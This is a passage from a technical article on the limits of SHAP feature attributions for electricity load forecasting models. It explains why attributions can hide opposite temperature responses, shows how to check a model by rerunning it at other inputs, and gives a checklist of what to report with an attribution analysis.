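| 31 | 1,210 | 1,190 |

Both models have a base value of 1,000 MW and forecast 1,200 MW today, so completeness requires that temperature be given +200 MW in both. One more degree raises the forecast in model A and lowers it in model B. Any rule that uses only the +200 MW must predict the same direction of change for both models, so it is right about one and wrong about the other. Its sensitivity and specificity therefore add up to 1, as they do for a coin toss.

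The same argument applies to models with many inputs because SHAP values are linear, meaning that the values for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate values. The difference between A and B is a function of temperature that is zero today and averages zero over the reference data, so its SHAP values under the marginal rule are all zero. Adding it to any load model, however complicated, reverses or distorts the response to heat near 30°C but leaves every attribution for today's forecast unchanged. A larger reference dataset doesn't help, since the difference only has to average zero over it.

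*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* shows that a method with both completeness and linearity isn't guaranteed to answer the user's question. Caraker and colleagues describe this result as a proof that the two properties can't coexist, which is wrong because SHAP has both. The paper doesn't show that attributions mislead on every model. For a linear model, the slope follows directly from the attribution. Model A is linear and today is 20 degrees above the reference average, so dividing its 200 MW attribution by 20 gives the correct 10 MW per degree. A typical load model is somewhere between the linear case and the worst case, and you can't tell where from the attribution alone.

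A forecaster can check an explanation by running the model with different inputs. Running each of the two models once at 31°C settles the matter. To find out whether extra heat ever lowers the forecast on a day like today, a forecaster can rerun the model at many temperatures in the plausible range. If the response is wrong over a tenth of that range, 30 temperatures chosen at random from it will all miss the error about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). Features calculated from temperature, such as degree days, must be recalculated for each run.

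To answer one such question for flood managers, Zheng and colleagues reran the model with more and more rain to find the smallest increase that would push a forecast over the high-water mark. On the simulated network, they tested how well the models forecast whether added rain would push the water over the mark, averaging accuracy on crossings and non-crossings. The models scored 63% to 72%, against 58% for a simple linear rule and 50% for always giving the same answer. These scores are modest, but unlike a bar in a waterfall plot, they measure what the manager wants to know.

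### What to write down with the numbers

Other people can check an attribution only if they know how the analyst calculated it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for this purpose, which they offer as a suggestion, not an agreed standard. Four of its items matter most for a SHAP analysis: the removal rule, the reference data, the estimator, and the size of the sample behind each estimate.

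The reference sample is easy to overlook because the breakdown always adds up to the forecast, even when the base value is off. Suppose a model's forecasts over a year have a standard deviation of 1,500 MW. With 100 random reference rows, the base value will typically miss the true yearly average by about 150 MW, and with 1,000 rows, by about 47 MW. The total of the attributions will be off by the same amount in the opposite direction. An analyst who supplies 1,000 rows to software that keeps only 100 should report a sample size of 100.

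Here is how the checklist might look for a load model, with related items merged:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and the number explained | XGBoost trained on 2021 to 2024; load 24 hours ahead, in MW |
| Features and groups | 40 columns; the two thermometers count as one feature |
| Reference data | 1,000 random January hours from the training years |
| Removal rule | Marginal |
| Estimator and its error | TreeSHAP with background data; no sampling of subsets |
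| Properties the method guarantees | Amounts add up to the forecast minus the base value |
| Control | Retrained on shuffled loads; the ranking disappeared |
| Faithfulness and stability | Direct reruns at ±2°C; ten seeds, with the feature pairs that swapped places |
| Known weaknesses | Lags 23 and 24 have a correlation of 0.98, so their split is arbitrary |

For a forecasting model, the report should add some details to the general checklist, including which period the explained forecasts come from, whether that period came after the training data, and whether the weather inputs were archived forecasts or later measurements. It should also list when each leading feature becomes available, as in the leakage check on the Texas features, because a leaked feature can pass every other check in the table.
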